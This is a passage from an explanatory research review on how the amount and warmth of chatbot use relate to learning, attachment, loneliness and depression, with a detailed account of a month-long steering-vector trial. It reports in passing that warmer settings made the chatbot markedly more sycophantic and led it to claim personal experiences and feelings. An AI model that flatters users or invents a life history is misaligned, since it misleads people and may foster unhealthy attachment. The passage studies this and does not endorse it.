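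Studies of longer use cover years, but the people in them chose for themselves how much to use AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT, and finds that students studied less and learned less. Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and inferred their AI use from patterns in their practice records, such as how often they solved a problem on the first attempt. Among ordinary users, those whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved slightly less. A typical difference in this measure corresponded to a reduction in improvement of about 6% of the average gain.

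Among programmers who had recently started and reached a university contest that bans AI, those who shifted more towards this style of practice tended to be on higher-scoring teams, though the result was borderline (p = 0.055). Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, screen out people who have AI solve their practice problems for them, so those who remain use it to help them practise. Alternatively, the best programmers may solve more problems on the first attempt as they improve, whether or not they use AI.

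*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that the effect of AI on students did not vary significantly with how many weeks they used it. This would be surprising if harm built up steadily, but less so if the amount of practice without AI matters more than the amount of AI use. Someone who uses AI for three hours a day and also works alone for an hour may keep a skill better than someone who uses AI for twenty minutes and never practices without it. Any threshold would then be a minimum amount of unaided practice, which a limit on hours of AI use could not guarantee.

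## What happens when a chatbot is made warmer and used for a month?

Kirk and colleagues came much closer to measuring a dose-response curve than the studies of skill did. They built five versions of one chatbot, from cold to very warm, and randomly assigned each person to talk to one version for a month.

They varied a quality they call relationship-seeking, which is broader than ordinary warmth. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had personal experiences, reveals more about itself over time and shows signs of caring about the relationship.

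### How a steering vector sets the strength

Kirk and colleagues changed numbers inside the model, Llama 3.1 70B, because written instructions are hard to adjust in even steps and easy for users to override.

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to the activations at one layer, can push the model's replies in a particular direction, such as towards a personality trait.

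To find a vector for warmth, the team collected about 16,000 examples written by AI models, each with a prompt, a warm reply and a cold reply. They then trained the vector on these examples and left the model itself unchanged. Write P₀ for the probability that the original model gives a certain reply, and P₁ for the probability after adding the vector. In simplified form, the training made this quantity as large as possible:

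log [P₁(warm) / P₀(warm)] − log [P₁(cold) / P₀(cold)]

The quantity is large when the vector makes the warm reply more likely and the cold reply less likely. About half the time, the training subtracted the vector and reversed the objective, so that the same vector could make the model warmer or colder.

During a conversation, the activations at the chosen layer then change according to

new activations = original activations + λ × v

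where v is the steering vector and λ is a multiplier that sets its strength. Suppose the activations were only three numbers, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and the vector was (0.4, 0.2, −0.6). With λ = 0.5, the new activations would be (2.2, −0.9, 0.2). When λ is 0 the model behaves as usual, and when λ is negative it becomes colder. The trial used values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Before the trial, 297 people rated conversations with the model at different settings of λ. Their ratings of its warmth rose linearly with λ, while their ratings of its coherence showed no significant linear trend. An uneven rise in warmth could have distorted the shape of the curves found in the trial. The team avoided settings above 1 or below −1, where the model did worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

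However, the vector also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The warmer versions were therefore probably more flattering too, and the trial cannot fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. A company that made its chatbot friendlier might well get the same mixture, but the trial cannot show whether warmth without flattery is harmless.

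### The trial and its main results

About 400 people used each of the five versions, for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed emotional and personal topics or debated British policy, with half in each group, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one session, 91% completed the month, and the assigned version made no difference to who dropped out. Participants therefore received close to the dose they were assigned.

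In a separate trial, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session with one of the same five versions. They had no further conversations before answering a follow-up survey about a month later.

The main comparison in the month-long trial is between the two warm versions and the two cold ones:

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Warm versions minus cold versions (points) |
|---|---|
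| Finding the chatbot engaging | 7.4 |
| Liking it | 5.4 |
| Finding it helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | 2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Thinking that AI seems conscious | 11.0 |
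| Believing that AI really is conscious | 4.9 |

Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, a pattern these averages hide. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel when a robot looks almost human. On this view, a chatbot that claims a life history and makes a show of its emotions goes beyond what people will accept from a machine.

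Belief that AI really is conscious followed a different pattern, rising roughly linearly with warmth. The warmest chatbot put people off somewhat, but it still changed what they believed about AI in general.

### Liking falls while wanting rises

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (being motivated to seek it out). The two usually go together, but people with an addiction can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for early signs of this with chatbots. They measured liking by asking people after each session how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot. Their main measure of wanting came from asking people each Friday how strongly they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were finished.

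In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. About half of this narrowing came from falling engagement with the warm versions, which dropped by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points out of 100 over the month. The rest came from engagement with the cold versions, which rose by 0.19 points per session.

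People's sadness about parting from the chatbot at the end of the week rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all five versions. They also felt less understood by it each week. Both changes were faster with the warmer versions. In a good friendship, the early excitement also fades, but the friends usually come to understand each other better.

The rise in sadness is weaker evidence of growing attachment than it looks, because most of the rise came in the final week. By then the conversations were ending for good, so people were answering a different question from the one on earlier Fridays. They were also about to lose a paid daily activity that most of them enjoyed. Neither explanation accounts for the faster rise with warmer versions, but that difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

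At the end of the study, the researchers also tested attachment by telling participants that the servers would shut down and letting them either spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once for the same pay. The 44% who said goodbye reported much more sadness than the others (66 points compared with 36). Moderately warm versions had the highest rate of goodbyes, but the warm versions on average did not differ significantly from the cold ones, because people who had used the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often. Some of them regretted it, and about 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

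### What the number needed to harm means here

Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. The number needed to harm of 23 means that about one more person showed this last pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

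The published odds ratio implies that about 25% of people with a warm chatbot showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with a cold one. Warmth therefore accounts for only a small share of the cases. Some people would probably show the same pattern with any daily activity that becomes dull but that they are still sorry to finish.

Talking about emotional topics instead of policy also had a number needed to harm of 23. The risk was roughly 27% for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot and 18% for people who discussed policy with a cold one, which gives a number needed to harm of 11. This comparison is probably the most relevant to companion apps, which combine a warm manner with personal conversation. The combined effect, about 9 additional cases per 100 people, is close to the sum of the two separate effects, so there is little sign that warmth and emotional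 topics amplify each other.

The figure of 23 is uncertain. The researchers tested only for an increase in risk, and the result (one-sided p = 0.025) implies a two-sided 95% interval from about zero to 9 additional cases per 100 people. The number needed to harm could therefore be as low as 11, or warmth could have no effect. The combined figure is more certain (p = 0.002), and a similar calculation gives a range of about 7 to 35.

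The classification is also crude, because it uses the direction of each trend and ignores its size. Someone whose liking for the chatbot fell by a point over the month counts the same as someone who came to detest it. About two thirds of participants became sadder about the conversations ending, partly because of the final week, so for many people a slight fall in liking was enough to put them in the dependency group.

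### No effect of warmth on mental health

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. The researchers combined the results into an emotional health score and a social health score. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

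These intervals make an average effect larger than about 0.1 SD in either direction unlikely. Warm versions improved people's mood by about 2.5 points more than cold ones right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People grew more attached to the warm chatbots, but their health and loneliness did not measurably differ from those of people who used the cold ones.

The subject of the conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who debated policy, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The difference may mean that emotional conversations did harm or that policy debates did good.

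Kirk and colleagues lean towards the second reading because people who debated policy for a month had better emotional health than people who had only one session, while people who discussed their feelings for a month did not differ from the single-session group. They suggest that emotional conversations with a chatbot take up time that people could have spent on something better for them. The evidence for a difference between the two topics is sound, but this explanation is much less certain because participants were not randomly assigned to a month of conversations or a single session.

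### How far the curve can be trusted

The experiment's main strength is that it assigned each person a version at random, so loneliness cannot explain why attachment was highest at a moderate setting. Several other measures also peaked at that setting, which would be surprising if the peak were just noise.

The location of the peak is less certain. The 0.5 setting did better than 0 and 1, but with only five settings tested, the true maximum could be at 0.3 or 0.7. The researchers drew the curves with polynomials of up to the third degree. A third-degree polynomial has four adjustable numbers, so it can fit five averages quite closely, whatever the true shape between them. Polynomials are also poorly suited to finding a threshold, because they are smooth and would tend to round off any sudden step.

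The fall at λ = 1 may be partly due to the model used. Llama 3.1 was already well behind the best systems during the trial in spring 2025. A more capable chatbot might be just as warm without seeming false, which would move the peak to a higher λ or remove it. The chatbot's claims of lived experience may also have put people off more than its friendliness did. Varying the components of warmth separately could test this, but a single vector changes them all together.

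Participants talked to the chatbot for only 1 hour 40 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes over the whole month, in twenty sessions of five to ten minutes. Someone who talks to a companion app for an hour a day would exceed that by the fourth day. The curve shows how effects varied with the chatbot's warmth, not with time spent talking, so two hours a day with a moderately warm chatbot could have effects that this experiment would not reveal. An average across a cross-section of British adults could also miss serious harm to a vulnerable few.

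Comparing the two trials gives the best evidence that repetition matters. After a month of sessions, warmth had raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points. In the single-session trial, it had no significant effect a month later (1.3 points). Warmth also raised belief that AI is conscious by 4.9 points after a month of sessions, compared with 0.9 points in the single-session trial. Each trial randomly assigned who had a warm chatbot, so each estimate is sound on its own.

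Comparing people across the trials gives weaker evidence. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session (about 44% of people compared with 28%). But people who sign up for 21 sessions with a chatbot may already like chatbots more than those who sign up for one. Randomly assigning people to one, five or twenty sessions would have avoided this problem and produced a second dose-response curve, for repetition.

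### Why an inverted U gives no simple safe limit

Kirk and colleagues also measured how warm ordinary AI models are. They had an AI model rate the replies of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and placed the results on the same scale as their own chatbot. The median model from 2025 was at λ = 0.28 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.39), which is closer to the peak at 0.5 than to the unaltered Llama at 0.

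The models were also becoming warmer, by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. In a separate check, each unit of λ added about 2.4 points on a similar scale, so the trend amounts to roughly 0.4 units of λ a year. At that rate, the median model would have reached the peak in about seven months. This is a rough projection, since the two analyses used different AI models for scoring and developers may not have kept making their models warmer at the same rate.

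Attachment follows an inverted U as warmth increases, with its peak at λ = 0.5, so making a chatbot less warm can make people more attached to it. This would happen if a developer turned a chatbot down from λ = 1 to 0.5. A regulator can set a maximum for most poisons because less is safer, but a maximum of 0.5 for warmth would permit the setting that produces the most attachment. A cap could still work if it were far enough below the peak, because less warmth means less attachment in that range.

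The trial found no level of warmth low enough to eliminate attachment, and even the coldest chatbot had users who wanted to say goodbye. A colder chatbot is also less pleasant to use, at least at first, and the trial gives no reason to expect better mental health in return. On this evidence, a colder chatbot may make sense to someone who thinks attachment to a machine is bad in itself, but not to someone who cares only about depression and loneliness.

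Commercial pressure probably pushes chatbots towards the level of warmth that users like most, whether they start above or below it. Warmth is most appealing in the first session, so a developer who trained a cold model on ratings of short conversations would make it warmer until users began to find it excessive. Liking and attachment peak at about the same level of warmth, so the most popular chatbot would also be the one that people became most attached to. Collecting ratings after several weeks of use might help, since ratings of the cold versions gradually improved.

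### Attachment, dependency or addiction?

Kirk and colleagues use the word "dependency" for wanting a chatbot more while liking it less, a label other researchers would object to. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues found no proof of addiction when they applied strict definitions from psychology in the twelve-study review that Dolan describes, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, feels secure enough because of them to explore the world, and is upset by separation. Liking someone's company or seeing them often is not enough to count as attachment.

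The month-long trial covers some of these functions. It measured distress at separation directly. Participants also reported whether they wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, which is close to seeking it out in distress. The goodbyes and the interest in future companionship suggest some desire to stay close. The published measures do not cover whether the chatbot gave people the confidence to explore. A brief weekly questionnaire is also weak evidence of a lasting bond.

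Addiction requires more than attachment. By the definition Dolan reports, use becomes problematic when people lose control of it, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite conflict and real harm. The trial could hardly have detected a loss of control, since the researchers set the schedule and paid people to keep to it. It also found no harm to average mental health from warmth. The trial therefore did not observe "dependency", which is a hypothesis about where the pattern might lead.

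The review by Impram and colleagues also has weaknesses. The team had lost the records of its original database search, so it reconstructed the set of studies and does not claim that the set is complete. Two of the twelve studies had not been peer reviewed. Addiction may exist even though the review did not find it, especially if few of the studies tested for it properly. One study surveyed students who used the companion app Replika and found that 90% were lonely and 90% felt at least moderately supported by the chatbot. The survey can't establish whether the app relieved their loneliness or prolonged it.

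Several other authors are cautious about the addiction label. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions the idea of ChatGPT addiction. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) reviews possible causes of compulsive use without treating it as an established diagnosis. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, reports that no official diagnosis exists and that many researchers have adapted their criteria from those for gaming, social media or internet use.

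Borrowed criteria can mislead because a programmer who uses AI all day and would struggle to work without it might score highly on a questionnaire about dependence, and so might someone who can't sleep without talking to a chatbot. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, argues that labels such as reliance, attachment and dependence refer to different processes. Yan also rates the evidence as thin. Of 22 empirical studies, 16 provided weaker evidence and 6 moderate.

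The best case for the addiction label comes from people who describe their own use that way. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people absorbed in role-play, people attached to an artificial companion, and people who can't stop pursuing questions. The team analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. Some users wrote that a chatbot dominated their thoughts at the expense of other activities, or that they had tried to quit and failed. These are standard signs of behavioural addiction, and a trial with ten-minute sessions could not have produced them.

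People who post about being addicted are not typical users, so their posts can't show how common such problems are, but they do make the idea of chatbot addiction harder to dismiss entirely. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, go further and propose treating heavy chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. Their paper is a viewpoint article based on emerging clinical observations, so it is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence of how often this happens.

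Grief over a lost chatbot is also hard to label. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* covers what happens when companies alter or withdraw companion chatbots. It treats emotional dependency as a real risk but concludes that the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder. People can grieve for a chatbot without having been addicted to it, just as they can grieve for a pet.

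The choice of label also determines which dose-response curve is relevant. Sadness at parting peaks at moderate warmth, but nobody has yet measured a curve for loss of control.

### Does it matter whether the chatbot remembers?

Memory might also strengthen a chatbot's effect on people, since people usually feel closer to someone who remembers what they said. In the month-long trial, people rated how well the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 when it had a memory and 33 when it did not. Memory had no effect on how much they liked the chatbot or on their mental health, but it did lead them to see the chatbot slightly more as a friend (3.0 points) and AI as more conscious (4.5 points).

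One reason may be that warmth already makes people feel the chatbot knows them. Even when the chatbot had no memory, people found the warm versions 13 points more personalised.

In a five-day experiment on relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a chatbot with memory, one with survey information about the person and one with neither. They found that repeated exposure changed how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice.

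In both experiments, therefore, memory mattered less than one might expect. The experiments used different models and subjects, which makes the shared finding more convincing. Neither result rules out a larger effect over years, when a chatbot could have far more information about someone than it can gather in five or twenty conversations.

The two studies seem to conflict on the effect of repeated use. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, people's opinion of the chatbot improved from day to day, whereas in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood every week. Timing could explain the difference. Kirk and colleagues first asked about feeling understood on the Friday of the first week, after five sessions, when the other experiment would already have ended. People may warm to a chatbot over the first few conversations and then gradually become disappointed,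 in which case a five-day study would record only the rise and weekly questionnaires would record only the decline.

The chatbots also differed in emotional intensity. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues' model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they instructed every version to avoid this. Their participants had longer sessions, but with a more restrained chatbot. A month-long trial with the same questions after every session could show whether feelings of closeness rise and then fall, and whether a warmer chatbot changes the timing.

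## Does time spent with chatbots affect loneliness and mental health?

In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, all participants followed the same short schedule, so the results cannot show whether longer use does more harm. Researchers have studied time spent with AI by surveying people about their use and symptoms, giving people a chatbot and recording how long they used it, and paying regular users to stop. The results seem to disagree. Daily users report more depression in surveys, but giving up AI for two weeks made people less lonely without improving their mood.

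### Depression among daily users

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. About one in ten used AI every day. Participants also filled in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27. Clinicians typically refer people who score 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate depression.

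After adjustment for age, income, education and similar characteristics, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points (about 0.16 SD) higher for depression than people who never used it. Daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression (a score of 10 or more) than everyone else. The increase in risk is smaller than 29%, because about 26% of people who used AI less than daily scored 10 or more, and raising the odds by 29% would bring that to about 31%, or 5 more people in every hundred.

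In the survey, scores did not rise steadily with frequency of use. People who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than non-users. The difference was slightly larger for people who used it once a day, but the two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart. Frequency is a crude measure of dose, since someone who asks two quick questions a day counts as a heavier user than someone who has one three-hour conversation.

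Why people use AI seems to matter more than how often they use it. Perlis and colleagues separated personal use from use for work and school, and found that only personal use was associated with more depressive symptoms. Daily use was linked to more symptoms among people aged 25 to 64 but not clearly among younger or older adults, and time on social media did not explain the link. *Beyond Frequency*, a 2026 study of Chinese university students, found no association between depressive symptoms and how often students used AI. Students who used it to search for information or translate had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for companionship, writing or programming had slightly more. Most of these students used AI often, averaging 4.27 on a five-point scale, so frequency varied little, which would make an association harder to detect.

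### Does the depression come first?

Perlis and colleagues write that their results fit equally well with AI causing depression, depression causing people to use AI, or neither. There is good reason to suspect that distress often comes first. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, found that those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for mental health advice. Young people who were already struggling probably looked for help in both places, though a chatbot may have told some of them to see a doctor. Of those who asked a chatbot, 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful.

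The same team later tested the order of events more directly in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). They analysed three waves of an earlier survey as if the data had come from a randomised trial. They weighted people who used AI at least several times a week and other respondents so that the two groups resembled each other at the start, then compared how their symptoms changed. The frequent users ended up with PHQ-9 scores 0.18 points lower relative to the others (95% interval −0.94 to 0.59).

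The upper end of that interval is well below the 1.08-point gap between daily users and non-users in the larger survey. If frequent use had caused the whole gap during the follow-up period, the emulated trial should have detected it. This is the strongest evidence that much of the gap has another cause.

The emulated trial isn't conclusive, however. Only 16% of the original participants returned, and the three waves spanned less than seven months. Frequent users had also started using AI before the study began. If AI raised someone's depression score in their first month of use and had no further effect, a study that began in their sixth month would find no change. The trial is therefore better evidence against a slow build-up of depression than against an early effect that levels off. It also measured averages, which could hide delusions or crises in a few vulnerable people.

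### When people choose their own minutes

Giving people a chatbot avoids some of these problems. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave adults a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The 981 people who finished averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to almost 28.

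People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the study and socialised less with other people. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and showed more signs of compulsive use. All these associations remained after adjustment for their scores on the same questionnaires at the start.

In the trial in which heavy users fared worse, the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how many minutes to spend, so the result doesn't by itself show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. Adjusting for initial loneliness only partly solves this problem. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot had no effect or helped a little. The researchers also took the starting scores for dependence and compulsive use at the end of the first week, so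 those scores may already have included some effect of the chatbot.

Participants in Fang and colleagues' study became slightly less lonely overall, but they also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

Even the comparison between voice and text is uncertain, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. After this adjustment, they found that text users were lonelier and more dependent than voice users who spent the same amount of time. But people with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so the adjustment compares typical users of that voice with unusually heavy text users. If lonely people tend to talk longer, text would look worse even if it did no more harm. Comparing the groups as the researchers assigned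 them, without adjusting for time, would avoid this problem.

### Who has emotional conversations with ChatGPT?

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, combined this trial with an analysis of how people use ChatGPT without instructions from researchers. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used AI models to check more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They paid particular attention to "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day.

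Emotional use was concentrated in a small share of users. Among about 6,000 English-speaking power users, most showed a given emotional cue rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would not describe these people's use well. Most power users showed no clear trend over the three months, but some became more emotional in their conversations and others less so.

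The trial had a similar tail of heavy users. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time, those in the highest tenths had significant declines in socialising and increases in emotional dependence. With only about 98 people in each tenth, the study could have missed smaller changes among lighter users. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study, so the results leave out most of those who dropped out.

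Comparing people who chose different ways of using a chatbot can mislead about its effects. On the ordinary platform, most emotional cues were between three and ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, text conversations contained more emotional cues overall. The people who choose voice mode, or their reasons for choosing it, probably explain much of the difference on the platform. Participants who were lonelier at the start of the trial also tended to have more emotional conversations, so the same kind of selection may explain some of the link between time spent with chatbots and loneliness.

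### Taking AI away

Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in their deactivation experiment by letting chance decide who gave up AI for two weeks and who for one day. Two weeks after the experiment ended, when everyone was free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was still there, at 0.16 SD. The researchers also measured how people spent their time:

| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group (SD) |
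|---|---|
| Loneliness during the experiment | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 |
| Feeling supported by other people | +0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 (not significant) |

The pattern fits displacement, the idea that time with a technology replaces time with other people. Surprisingly, these people hardly used ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the small exchanges that come with asking for help. Some participants described asking family members for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of using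 AI.

Only 8% of people in the two-week group explicitly mentioned turning to others for something they would have asked AI, though, and 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all. Another 9% credited having more free time or fewer distractions from their devices, which a break from any app might provide. The difference in time spent socialising widened over the two weeks, which is consistent with people gradually rebuilding habits. The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that extra socialising and more satisfying contact both contributed to the fall in loneliness. But they did not randomise how much people socialised, so people who felt less lonely for other reasons may have socialised more as a result.

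Participants knew which group they were in, and someone who has given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable and report it. The bonus was also much larger for keeping to the two-week break ($80) than the one-day break ($5.71). The loneliness result is more believable because neither emotional state nor overall psychological well-being changed. If the money or a general wish to please had inflated the answers, mood should have improved too. Dropout was 14% in the two-week group and 26% in the one-day group, but an analysis that corrected for this difference gave similar estimates.

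The estimate was larger at follow-up, but the 95% intervals overlap too much to show that the benefit grew. Calculated from the published p-values, they run from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD for the first estimate and from 0.03 to 0.30 for the second. The effect did last, however. If loneliness depended only on current AI use, it should have returned when people resumed using the chatbot. People in the two-week group said they were still using AI less, but ChatGPT's usage data, which about half of all participants shared, showed no significant difference. Perhaps some of the renewed contact with friends and colleagues continued after the break.

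These results can be reconciled with the depression research. The emulated trial, the deactivation experiment and the month-long comparison of warm and cold chatbots all found no average effect on mood or depressive symptoms. But loneliness is a different outcome, and AI could slightly reduce contact with other people without making the average user depressed. The gap in depression between daily users and others would then come mainly from differences in who uses AI.

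The experiment cannot show how AI affects the people most attached to it, because it admitted only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The effect of stopping may also differ from the effect of starting. Someone who takes up AI may lose a few casual conversations without noticing, whereas someone who suddenly has to do without it may make a point of asking people for help.

### Account age or daily minutes?

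Stopping helped people with older accounts more, but its benefit did not vary with daily minutes. If the analysis measured account age in standard deviations, as is usual, the estimates imply that stopping reduced loneliness by about 0.21 SD for someone whose account was one standard deviation older than average and had almost no effect for someone whose account was one standard deviation newer than average.

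This is hard to reconcile with the simplest idea of a cumulative dose. Epidemiologists often measure smoking in pack-years, which are packs a day multiplied by years of smoking. The equivalent for AI would be minutes a day multiplied by months of use. Doubling the minutes should then matter as much as doubling the months, but the experiment found no sign that minutes mattered.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more deeply integrated into people's routines over time. Minutes of use would not measure this well if what matters is how often AI replaces contact with other people. A programmer who spends three hours with ChatGPT might otherwise have worked alone, so those hours replace nobody. Asking it for a recipe takes one minute and may replace a phone call to a parent. The relevant dose would then be the number of times AI took the place of a person, and account age might be a rough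 guide to how long someone has been out of the habit of asking other people.

Early adopters may simply differ from latecomers, but limits in the data could also explain the findings. People estimated their own daily minutes, and errors in those estimates would hide a real relationship. The experiment also had no light users, and this narrower range of use made any effect of minutes harder to detect.

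The contrast between account age (p = 0.02) and daily minutes (p = 0.97) is also weaker than the p-values make it look. The coefficients were −0.109 and 0.002, each with a standard error of almost 0.05. If both measures were in standard deviations and the estimates were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The experiment gives researchers a good reason to record how long people have used AI and what it has replaced, but it does not show that daily minutes are irrelevant.

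### A year with artificial characters

Displacement should be easier to see when people use AI for company. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters, artificial partners and other personas. About a year later, 439 of them answered again.

How intensely people used the service at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later, after adjustment for initial well-being and later use. But heavy users tended to remain so, and people who used it heavily at the second survey had lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for much of the link. The association was small. One standard deviation (SD) more intensity was associated with 0.17 SD less in-person contact and, through that reduced contact, about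 0.02 SD lower well-being.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence of displacement, but they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and final well-being. Someone who moved to a new city during the year might lose contact with friends, and so feel worse and spend more time with a chatbot. The data would look the same if the chatbot had displaced time with friends. The deactivation experiment is much better evidence of displacement because participants were randomly assigned to stop using AI, though it studied assistants rather than companions.

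The year-long study is more useful for showing how the dose itself changes. People who used Character.AI intensely at first later used it more for companionship and disclosed more about themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they did so at the start. People who began mainly for companionship also used it more intensely later. This pattern would be expected if attachment and use increase each other, but lasting differences between people could also produce it. The people who returned for the second survey had been lighter users than those who did not, so the study may be least informative about the heaviest users. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but adjustment cannot show what happened to the people who dropped out.

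Another difficulty is that measures of intensity can mix the dose with the response. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a 2026 study of Character.AI users in *Nature Human Behaviour* by several of the same researchers, measured intensity with a seven-item scale. One item asked for time per day, while others asked whether people felt out of touch without the chatbots, would be sorry to lose them, or were proud to use them. Regret at losing a chatbot is closer to a sign of attachment than a measure of exposure. The team checked whether to separate behaviour from attitudes and found that the two were very closely correlated (0.88) and that its conclusions were essentially the same either way. With a correlation that high, surveys like this can hardly distinguish the effect of long hours from that of strong attachment.

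Zhang and colleagues also cite a longitudinal paper by Folk and Dunn, *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?* (2026), among the work that links AI companions to problems such as loneliness and reduced offline contact. Its title indicates that it examines both whether AI companionship predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later use, which a single survey cannot do. Even if one comes first, a third factor could cause both. For example, a bereavement might lead first to late-night conversations with a chatbot and then to months of loneliness.

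Other studies, including *AI companions reduce loneliness* by De Freitas and colleagues, suggest the opposite. Both sets of findings could be right, because a conversation with a chatbot might make someone feel less lonely that evening, while a year of such evenings might leave them with fewer friends. Toxicologists similarly distinguish the acute effects of a single dose from the chronic effects of long exposure, and the two can go in opposite directions.

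### Chatbots built to help

More use might be better, up to a point, for chatbots designed to improve mental health. Perlis and colleagues cite a randomised trial that found a benefit from a chatbot whose language model was specifically trained to discuss mental health symptoms. A 2022 review, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Ongoing Psychological Interventions for Emotional Problems*, found that depressive symptoms fell in five controlled studies of AI tools used in therapy, and in four studies that only compared people before and after. These tools predate today's chatbots, so the review supports the general approach more than any current product.

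*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial, run at several universities, of an AI intended to support well-being before problems develop. Loneliness fell faster and sense of belonging improved more among students who had the AI than among those who did not. Both effects were small and only just significant (p = 0.038 and p = 0.030). The emotional benefit seemed to come mainly from more positive feelings, and there was less evidence that the AI reduced anxiety, anger or low mood.

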